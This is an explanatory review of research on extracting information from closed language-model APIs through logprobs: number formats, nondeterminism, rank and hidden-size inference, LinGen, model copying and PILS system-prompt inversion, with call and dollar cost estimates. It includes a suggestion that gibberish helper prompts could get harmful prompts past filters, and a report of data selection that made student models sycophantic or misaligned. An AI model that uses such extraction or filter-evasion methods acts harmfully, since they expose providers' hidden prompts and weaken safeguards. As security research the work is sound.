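To identify the format from 20 logprobs, Zhang and colleagues search for a constant that turns them all back into numbers the format can store. A 32-bit constant has about 4 billion possible values, and trying them all would take hours.

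A shortcut makes the search take milliseconds. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 values, so the first logit must be one of them. Each possible value implies one constant, which the method adds to the other 19 logprobs. It rejects the constant as soon as one of the sums isn't a value the format can store.

For example, suppose an API returns the logprobs −0.536, −1.161 and −2.286. If the first logit was 20.125, the constant is 20.661 and the other two logits are 19.5 and 18.375. All three are multiples of 0.125, as bfloat16 requires in this range. A first logit of 20 would also work, since the others would be 19.375 and 18.25. The method can therefore identify the format without finding the original logits.

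The method tries the coarsest formats first, because their values usually exist in finer formats too. A bfloat16 logit has about a 1 in 32 chance of fitting the coarsest 8-bit format, so the chance that all 20 logits would fit is around 1 in 2^100. If no smaller format fits, the method reports 32-bit. It must allow an error of about 0.00001, because 32-bit rounding prevents adding the constant back from restoring the logits exactly.

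The two 8-bit formats are harder to tell apart. In a test with simulated rounding on a small open model, the method mistook E4M3 for E5M2 in 11% of cases. Collecting more logprobs usually prevents this error, because E4M3 logits eventually include a value that E5M2 can't store.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 and found 32-bit logits. By the estimate above, rounding would affect a rank measurement far more on GPT-4o, which has bfloat16 logits, than on Gemini 2.0 or GPT-3.5. But the test detects only the format of the numbers that enter softmax. If a model computes its logits in bfloat16 and then multiplies them by a 32-bit number, the test will detect 32-bit numbers, even though their rounding errors are still as large as in bfloat16.

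### Why identical queries give different answers

Even greedy decoding doesn't make an API's answers repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight.

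The underlying cause is that the order of additions affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds their sum to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of calculations at once, and they finish at unpredictable times. He found that this isn't the main reason the order varies, though many people had assumed it was. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and the software for running language models generally avoids operations whose order can vary.

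The number of requests that the server processes together varies. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs choose how to divide up a sum based on the size of their input. Each processor core can compute a whole sum when there are many requests in a batch. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the program may split each sum between several cores and add up the parts. The user's numbers therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

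Another reason, according to Chauvin and colleagues, is that a provider may send successive requests to different GPUs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that servers may reuse stored results or process a long prompt in pieces. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical change can also send a token to a different block of the network.

More precise formats reduce the variation but don't always remove it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model ran on four GPUs in several configurations. Its accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points in bfloat16 and 6.9 points in FP16. For a model of similar size that doesn't write out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.9 points in bfloat16 and zero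 in FP16.

Those results concern the final text, but for rank inference, the size of the changes in the logits matters more. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes directly by running each of 10 exam questions 50 times alongside other questions, using four open models and four types of accelerator chip. The variation was similar across all models and chips, and it grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16.

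The probabilities changed most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly changed near 0 or 1. But the logits varied by similar amounts at every probability. Adding 0.1 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525 and a probability of 0.001 to only 0.0011, but in both cases the difference between that token's logit and every other token's logit changes by 0.1. Rank inference uses these differences, so rare tokens are no more stable for this purpose than common ones.

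### Recovering one list from an API that keeps changing

If the API returned a full list from a single run of the model, most of this variation would be harmless, because changes in the earlier layers would change the hidden state h slightly but the list would still lie in the output subspace. But recovering a list through top-5 access takes about 25,000 calls, and the hidden state can differ between calls.

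To see why this matters, suppose an API for the four-token toy model sometimes computes h = (2, 1) and sometimes h = (2, 1.1). The table gives each token's logit minus token 3's logit.

| Token | h = (2, 1) | h = (2, 1.1) | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −5.1 | −5.1 |

The model's equation is y1 + 2·y2 − 2·y3 − y4 = 0, and both original lists satisfy it. The mixed list takes tokens 1 and 2 from one hidden state and token 4 from the other, so the left side is 0.1 instead of 0. A matrix of such mixed lists has too high a rank.

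Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API gave varying answers, and designed a method for an API that picks at random from n fixed outputs. It relies on the fact that a bias on other tokens doesn't change the gap between two unbiased ones:

1. Find the two most likely tokens and leave them without a bias.
2. Raise k − 2 other tokens into the top k, so that the API returns all of these along with the two unbiased tokens.
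3. Use the gap between the two unbiased tokens to identify which of the n outputs this answer came from, and file the new logprobs under that output.
4. Repeat until one of the outputs has a complete list.

In the toy model, tokens 3 and 1 are the most likely, and their gap is 1 for one hidden state and 1.1 for the other. To complete the list for a chosen output, the user has to cover v/(k − 2) groups of tokens, and each group takes n calls on average before that output comes up. The total is about nv/(k − 2) calls. With v = 100,000 tokens, k = 5 and n = 4, this is about 133,000 calls, compared with 25,000 for a stable API.

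This works well if the variation comes from a few machines that each give a fixed answer. It works less well if the numbers also depend on the load, because n could then be large. Coarse logits can also lead the user to combine different outputs without noticing. In bfloat16, the gap between two logits above 16 is always a multiple of 0.125, so two different outputs can easily have the same gap. If k is large enough, leaving a third token without a bias would give a more distinctive label, but the user would learn one less logprob per call.

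A user can also reduce the noise by averaging repeated measurements. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. If a user measures every gap N times and takes the mean, the resulting list approaches the list for the average hidden state, and that list lies in the output subspace. The user has to average the logprobs, because averaging probabilities would break the linear equations. The mix of outputs also has to stay the same throughout the measurements. The error shrinks only as 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many calls.

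Providers could also make their answers repeatable. Horace He wrote GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies to a prompt about Richard Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Repeatable answers would also make rank inference easier, since the user would no longer have to sort or average them.

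### Output biases and normalisation

Some models add a learned constant to each token's logit, so that z = Wh + β. Users can't see or change this output bias, unlike the logit bias in an API. It adds the same vector to every output, which normally raises the rank of the centred logits by one.

Suppose the toy model adds 1 to token 4's logit for every prompt. The left side of its equation then always equals −1 instead of 0. Subtracting one output from another cancels this constant, so the differences satisfy the original equation. A user can therefore subtract the average output from every output before counting the singular values.

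This step also distinguishes LayerNorm, where it lowers the rank by one, from root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), where it normally doesn't. An output bias complicates that test, as the table of usual ranks shows.

| Final normalisation | Output bias | Rank of centred logits | Rank after subtracting the average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | no | d | d |
| RMSNorm | yes | d + 1 | d |
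| LayerNorm with a learned constant | no | d | d − 1 |
| LayerNorm with a learned constant | yes | d | d − 1 |

The output bias makes no difference in the last row because it merges with LayerNorm's own constant into a single fixed vector.

A fall of one in the rank therefore does not identify LayerNorm by itself, since RMSNorm with an output bias produces the same fall. The user also has to know or guess the hidden size. If it is 4,096, a fall from 4,096 to 4,095 suggests LayerNorm, while a fall from 4,097 to 4,096 suggests RMSNorm with an output bias. Carlini and colleagues checked for this mistake with Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that uses RMSNorm and has biases. They knew its hidden size and correctly found no drop below it.

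Finding a difference of one dimension requires care with rounding. Carlini and colleagues first subtracted a single output from all the others, which always worked in 32-bit arithmetic but not in less precise formats. Subtracting the average output worked better, probably because a single output contains rounding errors, and subtracting it adds the same errors to every row. For bfloat16, we estimate that these shared errors would create one false direction with a singular value of about 800, far above the noise floor of 14. This false direction would replace the one whose absence the user is trying to detect. Averaging 5,000 outputs reduces the shared error about 70-fold, which puts the false direction below the noise floor.

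### Capped logits

Some models limit how large a logit can be. Google's Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit z with

c·tanh(z/c)

where c is 30. The function changes small logits very little and keeps every result between −30 and 30. A logit of 10 becomes 9.6, and a logit of 20 becomes 17.5.

The cap isn't linear, so the outputs no longer lie in the subspace. With c = 3, the toy model's logits of 2, 1, 3 and −2 become 1.75, 0.96, 2.28 and −1.75, and the left side of its equation is 0.86 instead of 0. The rank can then rise well above d, and subtracting the average output doesn't bring it back down. A drop near d might still be visible if most logits are small compared with c.

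Someone who has the capped logits and knows c can undo the cap exactly, apart from rounding. But logprobs give the capped logits only up to a common shift, and undoing the cap with the wrong shift gives the wrong logits. The user would have to find the right shift for every output, perhaps by searching for the values that minimise the rank. Chen and Gong's rounding method could supply the shift if the software adds the user's bias after the cap. Undoing the cap also magnifies rounding errors in the largest logits, by about 15 times for a capped value of 29.

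A smooth cap doesn't change the order of the tokens, however. Finlayson and colleagues later showed that full token rankings are enough to recover W approximately. Their method should therefore work equally well on a capped model, provided that the API returns enough of the ranking and rounding doesn't create too many ties.

### Mixtures of softmaxes and small vocabularies

A mixture of softmaxes removes the limit on rank almost completely. Yang and colleagues measured this on Penn Treebank with a vocabulary of 10,000. An ordinary model with a hidden size of 400 had a rank of 400, while a mixture of 15 softmaxes with a hidden size of 280 had a rank of 9,981. Even three softmaxes gave a rank of 6,467. Counting singular values would therefore reveal almost nothing about the hidden size, and there is no simple correction.

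The mixture of softmaxes took two to three times as long to train in most settings, which helps explain why attackers rarely encounter one. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar name and are much more common, but their experts operate inside the network and affect only h, so the model still multiplies one hidden state by one output matrix. Yang and colleagues tested a model that averaged its hidden states before softmax, and its rank was exactly its hidden size of 280.

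Rank inference also can't determine the hidden size when the vocabulary is smaller than the hidden size. Some models read and write individual bytes, so their vocabulary contains only the 256 byte values and perhaps a few special tokens. With 256 tokens and a hidden size of 1,024, W has more columns than rows, and the centred logits can fill all 255 available dimensions. The rank then shows only that the hidden size is at least 255. More queries can't help, because models with hidden sizes of 1,024 and 4,096 could produce exactly the same set of outputs. Finlayson and colleagues suggest byte-level models as a defence, though a provider would have to train a new model.

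### Settings and filters that change the returned logprobs

Some software returns logprobs only after applying the sampling settings. Temperature does not affect the rank, because dividing the logits by T gives W(h/T), which is in the same subspace. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so those entries no longer fit the low-rank structure. The user can turn the penalty off or leave those tokens out of the matrix.

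Filters are a bigger obstacle because they set the probabilities of some tokens to zero and rescale the rest. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the removed tokens have no finite log-probability. A top-k filter keeps only the k most likely tokens, while a top-p filter keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold.

With a top-p threshold of 0.95, the toy model keeps tokens 3, 1 and 2 and discards token 4. Rescaling adds the same amount to the three remaining logprobs, so the gaps between them are still correct. But the model's only equation includes token 4, so the user can no longer test that equation.

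A real model has the same problem on a larger scale, since a filter that keeps 50 tokens leaves far too few to measure a hidden size of 4,096. If the software adds the user's logit bias before filtering, the user can raise any token's logit enough to pass the filter, and the reference-token method works as usual. If the software filters first, a bias can't bring back a discarded token, and the inference fails unless the user can turn the filter off.

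## Low rank across whole sequences

The output matrix W limits a model's scores for one next token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a looser pattern over longer stretches of text. In the models they tested, the scores after one prompt are roughly a weighted sum of the scores after other prompts, and the same weights still apply as the text continues.

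W doesn't guarantee this. In the four-token toy model, the centred logits for prompt C were those for prompt A minus those for prompt B, so the weights were 1 and −1. If we add the same word to the end of all three prompts, the network computes three new hidden states, and nothing in W forces the new state for C to equal A's minus B's.

### The extended logit matrix

Golowich and colleagues arrange a model's outputs in a table they call the extended logit matrix. Each row stands for a prompt, and each column for a continuation paired with a possible next token. The entry is that token's centred logit after the model has read the prompt followed by the continuation.

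If the only continuation is the empty one, this is the ordinary table of next-token logits, whose rank is at most d. If the table includes every continuation up to some length, a single row contains all the logits needed to write a reply to that row's prompt. You look up the logits for the first token, pick a token, move to the columns for continuations that begin with it, and repeat.

The hidden size doesn't limit the rank of this larger table. Suppose a model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a hidden size of 1. Its hidden state is 1 if the last two tokens repeat the two before them, and 0 otherwise. Token 0's logit equals the hidden state, and token 1's is its negative. The table shows token 0's logit.

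| Prompt | Then 00 | Then 01 | Then 10 | Then 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No row is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 4. If the prompt and the continuation each had n tokens, the rank would be 2^n, and the hidden size would still be 1. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas also note in slides for a Stanford seminar (*ReFoRM Reading Group*, 2026) that transformers don't have this kind of low rank in the worst case.

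### Measuring the approximate rank

Golowich and colleagues tested five trained models: OLMo 1B and 7B, Llama 1B, Gemma 1B and Mamba 1.4B, which isn't a transformer. They took about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from different Wikipedia passages, so joining a prompt to a continuation usually produced text that changed subject halfway through. The full table would have had about 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each continuation on its own. Keeping 200 tokens or a random 50 gave similar results, as did replacing Wikipedia with scientific papers, code, mathematics or web pages.

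For ordinary next-token logits, the singular values drop suddenly after the d-th. In the extended table they fell gradually, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−α). Golowich and colleagues fitted α for each model.

| Model | α |
|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.573 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.565 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.563 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.561 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.536 |
| OLMo 1B before training | 0.374 |

When α is above 0.5, the squares of the singular values add up to a finite total however large the table grows, so each level of accuracy needs only a fixed rank. When α is below 0.5, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the table.

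However, α is only just above 0.5 for the trained models, and a fixed rank can still be enormous. If OLMo 7B's power law held for an unlimited table, the error would shrink as r^(−0.036) for a rank of r, so halving it would require multiplying the rank by about 230 million. For Llama 1B, the factor would be about 13,000. The fitted α also tended to fall slightly as the tables grew, so it might not stay above 0.5 for all possible texts.

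Golowich and colleagues also turned the low-rank approximations back into probabilities and compared them with the model's own using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. The average divergence fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and followed a similar curve when they cut the table to a sixteenth of its size.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, found that the average error in the individual logits of OLMo 2 1B fell roughly as r^(−0.1), where r is the rank. Doubling the rank therefore lowers the error by about 7%, and raising it from 5 to 500 lowers the error by about 37%.

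The architecture limits the rank of next-token logits to at most d. This limit is exact apart from rounding, and it holds both before and after training. Low rank across sequences is approximate, and the evidence for it is empirical. Training produces it. In OLMo 1B, the low-rank approximation improved sharply early in training, then slowly worsened somewhat. Mehrotra and colleagues list why it appears as an open question. The singular values also have no sudden drop at d, so one can't read a model's hidden size from the extended table as one can from next-token logits.

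### Writing a reply from other prompts' outputs

Rows that are close together in the table usually belong to prompts on similar subjects. The nearest match for a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was one about a Canadian air base. Some matches were odder, such as airline deregulation with Green parties.

The weights that relate prompts to one another also turned out to be fairly stable. Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens of all the continuations to make nonsense, and most of the relationships between prompts survived. Different trained models also shared many of them. This suggested that a user could find the weights with one set of continuations and then use them to write new text. The resulting procedure, LinGen, has four steps:

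1. Collect 40,000 helper prompts of 8 to 30 tokens each, and 10,000 continuations of up to about 22 tokens each.
2. Run the model on the target prompt followed by each continuation. Use linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce these logits from the helper prompts' logits.
3. Run the model on every helper prompt, multiply each set of logits by its weight, add them up, apply softmax and sample a token.
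4. Append the token to every helper prompt and return to step 3.

The model never receives the target prompt after step 2. In a harder version, Golowich and colleagues shuffled tokens among the helper prompts and among the step 2 continuations, so that both were nonsense.

They used OLMo 1B to write five 15-token replies to each of 50 target prompts from Wikipedia. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's real predictions, summed over the 15 tokens, so lower is better.

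| Method | Ordinary helper prompts | Nonsense helper prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| OLMo 1B at an earlier stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| LinGen with weights fitted to the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo 1B reading only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

The weights in the third row use only the ordinary table of next-token logits. They worked well for the first token but much worse after that, so LinGen's advantage comes from fitting the weights to longer continuations. Even with nonsense helper prompts, LinGen came closer to the finished model than the earlier version of OLMo 1B, which had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens. LinGen does get some help at later positions, where the helper prompts include the tokens it has already generated.

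With ordinary helpers, the sample replies were mostly fluent and on topic. A prompt about an Oklahoma radio station led to a plausible sentence about its owner. With nonsense helpers, one reply described the same station as "a reading of a Victim News radio station licensed to Tulsa", which is still about a radio station in Oklahoma but is garbled. Another reply, to a prompt about an actress, was mostly stray formatting codes.

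LinGen is also very expensive. Each new token takes 40,000 runs of the model, so a 15-token reply takes 600,000.

Golowich and colleagues suggest that the method might get harmful prompts past a filter, since the helper prompts can look like gibberish. But step 2 sends the target prompt to the model 10,000 times, and a filter could block it then. An attacker would need to find the weights on another model, such as an open one, and transfer them. The overlap between models makes this plausible, but Golowich and colleagues did not test it, and Mehrotra and colleagues still listed it as an open question in April 2026.

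Logit-linear selection, a related use of linearity, does carry over between models. Golowich, Liu and Shetty developed the method with other researchers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested it. The method takes pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and measures how much a system prompt widens the gap between their logprobs in a teacher model. A student model is then trained on the pairs selected by this score, without the system prompt. In the tests, data selected this way made different student models sycophantic or misaligned. This is evidence that linear relationships between logprobs have practical effects, but the tests didn't measure the rank of the extended table.

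### An equivalent network

If the rank were exactly d, a much simpler network could replace the model. An input-switched affine network (ISAN) keeps a state x of d numbers and computes its logits as Bx, where the matrix B does not depend on the tokens. After each token, it multiplies x by a matrix that depends on that token. The matrices may vary with the position in the text. Golowich and colleagues proved that an ISAN with a state of d numbers can reproduce a model exactly if and only if the model's extended table has rank at most d for prompts of every length.

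For example, suppose a source produces three random bits and then a check bit. The check bit should be 0 if the first and third bits are equal and 1 if they differ, but it is wrong 10% of the time. An ISAN can predict the check bit using a single number, x, which starts at 1. It multiplies x by −1 if the first bit is 1, ignores the second bit, and multiplies x by −1 again if the third bit is 1. The logits for the check bit are 1.1x for 0 and −1.1x for 1. After the bits 101, x is back to 1, and softmax gives 0 a probability of 0.90.

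The extended table for the first two bits shows the low rank. The entries are the logits of 0 as the check bit.

| First two bits | Third bit is 0 | Third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 or 01 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 10 or 11 | −1.1 | 1.1 |

The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1. The same reasoning proves one half of the theorem. Adding tokens multiplies x by fixed matrices, so the logits after any continuation are linear functions of the d numbers in x. To prove the other half, Golowich and colleagues choose d basis prompts and describe every other prompt by its weights on them. Appending a token to the basis prompts gives new rows that are weighted sums of the basis rows for the next length, so a fixed matrix updates the weights.

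The theorem concerns logits, and a table of probabilities can have a much higher rank. Consider a model that reads n random bits and then repeats them. An ISAN can approximate this model as closely as desired using n + 1 numbers. Each of the 2^n possible prompts has a different correct continuation, so a table of the continuations' probabilities would have rank 2^n. Real models have a similar problem, because the texts they are likely to write after different prompts hardly overlap.

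### Learning a model from queries

In the December 2025 paper, Golowich and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can copy a model whose extended table is close enough to low rank. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can submit any text and receive the logprobs of every possible next token, because samples of the model's text wouldn't be enough. If the check bit depended on a secret selection from hundreds of bits, an ISAN could still represent it easily, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method can find the selection from noisy samples.

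The algorithm chooses a set of basis prompts and a set of test continuations. It samples new texts from the model and looks for weights that reproduce their logits on the test continuations. It then checks those weights on fresh continuations. If they fail on one, it adds that continuation to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction, and there are only about d directions at each position, so the process must end. The algorithm also solves for the weights at all earlier positions together, because updating them one token at a time could make errors grow exponentially.

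The result is a program that generates text without further access to the original model. Its distribution over whole texts is close to the model's in total variation distance. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced readable but flawed text, such as a description of a bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

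The theorem doesn't yet apply to the language models tested, because it requires the approximation error to fall as 1/d^C, where d is now the rank of the approximation and C is a sufficiently large constant. The measured error for OLMo 2 1B fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold would require multiplying the rank by 10 billion.

A polynomial number of queries can also be far too many to make in practice. The algorithm needs logits for every basis prompt followed by every possible token. With a rank of 500 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is at least 50 million queries for each position in the text. As Nie and colleagues point out, most production APIs don't return the full lists of logits that the theorem assumes. Even with the top-5 logprobs and logit bias that OpenAI offered in early 2024, each list took about 25,000 calls, so the total would be more than a trillion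 calls per position.

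## Compressing output distributions for prompt inversion

Prompt inversion means reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. The usual approach is to train a second model, called an inverter, to generate the prompt from them. The logprobs for a whole reply should reveal more about the prompt than those for its first token alone, but a reply of T tokens comes with T lists of v logprobs, where v is the vocabulary size. For 32 tokens from Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, that is just over a million numbers.

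Because a language model's logits are low-rank, most of the log probabilities it outputs for each token are redundant. Nazir and colleagues used this in prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), a method that needs about 4,200 numbers per token of a Llama 2 reply instead of 32,000.

The earlier method, from Morris and colleagues, used only the list of logprobs for the reply's first token. It split the list into 42 pieces and fed each piece to the inverter as if it were a word.

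To test whether the probabilities for the next token reveal words much earlier in the text, Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. When the replaced word was far back, the probabilities of the likely tokens hardly moved, but many digits in the full list of probabilities still changed. Much of the information about the prompt is therefore in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

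### How PILS compresses a reply

PILS has four steps:

1. Choose a random set of d + 100 tokens and a reference token, and use the same ones for every prompt.
2. Let the target model write a reply with greedy decoding. At each position, subtract the reference token's logprob from those of the chosen tokens.
3. Pass each position's log-ratios through a small adapter network, which produces a vector of the length the inverter expects.
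4. Feed the T vectors to the inverter's encoder as if they were T words. The decoder then writes out the prompt.

Because log-ratios are linear in the hidden state h, two of them determine the whole list in the four-token toy model. With token 4 as the reference, the log-ratios for tokens 1 and 2 are (4, 3) when h = (2, 1), and they would be (4, 1) if the hidden state at the next position were (2, −1). The inverter learns directly from these pairs, so the attacker doesn't need to know W or recover the hidden states.

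In exact arithmetic, d log-ratios preserve all the information in the output distribution if the tokens are well chosen. But if the toy model had a fifth token with the row (0, 0), its log-ratio to token 4 would be h_1, half of token 1's. Choosing tokens 1 and 5 would therefore give h_1 twice and leave h_2 unknown.

Nazir and colleagues found that d + 100 random tokens worked better than the first d tokens in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of the first d tokens have nearly dependent rows in W. The 100 extra tokens make it less likely that a direction is missing or so weak that it is lost to rounding.

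When Morris and colleagues removed part of the list of logprobs in the earlier work, their inverter did poorly until they had restored almost all of it. Yet because the logits are low rank, about 4,100 of Llama 2's 32,000 logprobs should contain all the information. The inverter probably couldn't use all of it because it had learned to read complete lists, and Morris and colleagues had filled the gaps with an average value.

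The inverter in PILS is T5-base, a pretrained text model with 222 million parameters that represents each word as 768 numbers. Llama 2's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear adapter would have to discard most of its directions. Nazir and colleagues therefore used a nonlinear adapter with one hidden layer, which can keep more of the useful information. The adapter must still fit everything into 768 numbers, so it may lose information even though the compression to log-ratios is lossless in theory.

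Compression also makes the inverter's input much shorter. The earlier method would cut 32 full lists into 1,344 pieces for the encoder to read, while PILS produces 32 vectors. The compressed data for 16-token replies to 2 million prompts still took up more than 500 gigabytes, but full lists would have taken nearly eight times as much. Training the inverter took about a week on four GPUs.

### What compression gains and what longer replies gain

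Nazir and colleagues trained their inverters on about 2 million instructions and tested them on held-out prompts from the same collection. They also tested them on two datasets from outside that collection: Alpaca Code, which contains programming requests, and Anthropic HH, which comes from conversations collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly.

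| Method | Held-out instructions | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-step method | 17.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Earlier method, tuned for Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| output2prompt (reads text only) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps, tested on 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps, tested on 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
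| PILS, trained on 32 steps, tested on 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps, tested on 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

With one step, PILS recovered 24.3% of the held-out instructions, compared with 17.0% for the earlier method. Both start from the same information, so the gain presumably comes from putting it in a form that is easier to learn from. But the gain isn't consistent. The tuned version of the earlier method did almost as well as PILS on these prompts and better on the other two sets. On the base version of Llama 2, which hasn't been trained as a chat assistant, the two single-step methods recovered 27.0% and 26.6%.

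Compression mainly helps by making longer replies practical. Of the 34-point improvement from 17.0% to 51.1%, about 7 points appear in the single-step comparison, and the other 27 come from using more steps.

Much of the improvement on code came from giving the inverter longer replies than it had trained on. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4% of the code prompts from 16 steps and 56.7% from 32. Training on 32 steps added only 3 more percentage points. This surprised Nazir and colleagues, who suggest that T5 had already learned to handle longer sequences during its original training. An inverter trained on a single step didn't benefit from longer replies.

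Longer replies help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" once the reply contained "fear". In another, it recovered "felt" when the model produced "have", which is harder to explain as repetition.

If repetition accounts for most of the recovery, the text of the reply might be nearly as useful as the logprobs. This is partly true for the base model. The text-only inverter output2prompt recovered 41.0% of the held-out instructions, close to the 44.7% that PILS recovered with 16 steps but further below the 51.2% it recovered with 32.

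A simpler approach is to ask the model for its prompt. The best wording recovered 61.5% of the code prompts and 64.5% of the Anthropic HH prompts from base Llama 2, compared with 48.1% and 35.4% for PILS using 32 steps. But asking Llama 2 Chat never recovered a prompt exactly, so logprobs seem most useful when a model has learned not to repeat its prompt word for word.

These comparisons don't show exactly how much the logprobs add, because output2prompt uses many separate outputs for each prompt (about 64, according to *PTP* by Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), while PILS uses one continuous reply. A cleaner test would train the same inverter on the text of the replies that PILS uses, without their logprobs.

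### Harder prompts and newer models

On Anthropic HH, the best version of PILS recovered only 13.0% of prompts exactly, but its average token F1 score was 65.7 out of 100. Token F1 combines the share of the inverter's output tokens that were in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that it recovered.

A nearly correct reconstruction can still omit important details. One prompt was a request to edit Python code to remove errors and improve readability. The inverter recovered the request to edit the code for readability but omitted Python and the removal of errors.

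Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat. With training on 16 steps and testing on 32, PILS recovered 32.6% of Llama 3's held-out instructions, 21.6% of its code prompts and 5.1% of its Anthropic HH prompts, compared with 45.4%, 56.7% and 9.9% for Llama 2. Nazir and colleagues think Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and following instructions may explain the difference. However, they trained its inverter for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, which could also account for some of the gap.

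System messages, the instructions a provider places before a user's text, are the most obvious target, and PILS did much worse on them. Nazir and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat "Who are you?" and used 64 steps of its reply. The token F1 score was 38.3 on one collection of system messages and 34.1 on another. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7. An inverter with these scores might reveal what a system message is about, but it would often get the wording wrong. The score on the second collection is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 messages.

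### The cost of attacking a closed model

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the earlier method needs all 100,277 logprobs at one position. PILS needs about 4,600 per position, a 22-fold reduction, so it can use up to 21 positions and still need fewer logprobs in total. The 4,600 figure is based on the hidden size that Finlayson and colleagues measured before they settled on a guess of 4,096.

The most accurate version of PILS isn't cheaper, though, because it uses 64 positions and therefore about 294,000 logprobs. With the top-5 access that OpenAI offered in early 2024, the reference-token method would collect them in about 74,000 calls. If the API returned only tokens, the best bias search would take about 1.1 million calls. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's prices, we estimate that the two methods would cost about 37 cents and $5.40 respectively, assuming very short inputs. Real costs would be higher because each call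 also has to include the prompt and the reply so far.

Training the inverter would be far more expensive. Nazir and colleagues ran their target models themselves, so they could read the logprobs directly. Collecting 16 steps for 2 million prompts from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have taken about 147 billion logprobs, or 37 billion calls with top-5 access. That would have cost at least $184,000 at the same prices. A smaller training set would cost less but probably produce a worse inverter.

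An attacker could avoid this cost by training an inverter on an open model and transferring it to the closed one. The two vocabularies differ, but they usually share thousands of tokens. For example, Llama 2 shares 24,184 tokens with Mistral and 13,324 with GPT-4o. Nazir and colleagues take the target model's logprobs for the shared tokens, find the Llama 2 hidden state that comes closest to reproducing them, and give that state's log-ratios to the Llama 2 inverter. This worked much worse than training on the target itself. On Mistral 7B Instruct, PILS had a token F1 of 37.7 for the held-out instructions, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. It also scored lower than output2prompt on both unfamiliar sets. The inverter may have learned details specific to Llama 2's logprobs, while one that reads only text has to rely on patterns that more models share.

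### How realistic the access is

PILS assumes that an attacker can get the logprobs of the same d or so tokens at every position of the reply. Nazir and colleagues gave OpenAI's API as an example, because it offered logit bias, greedy decoding and the top token's logprob. That example is now dated, since OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version used for the 4,600 estimate.

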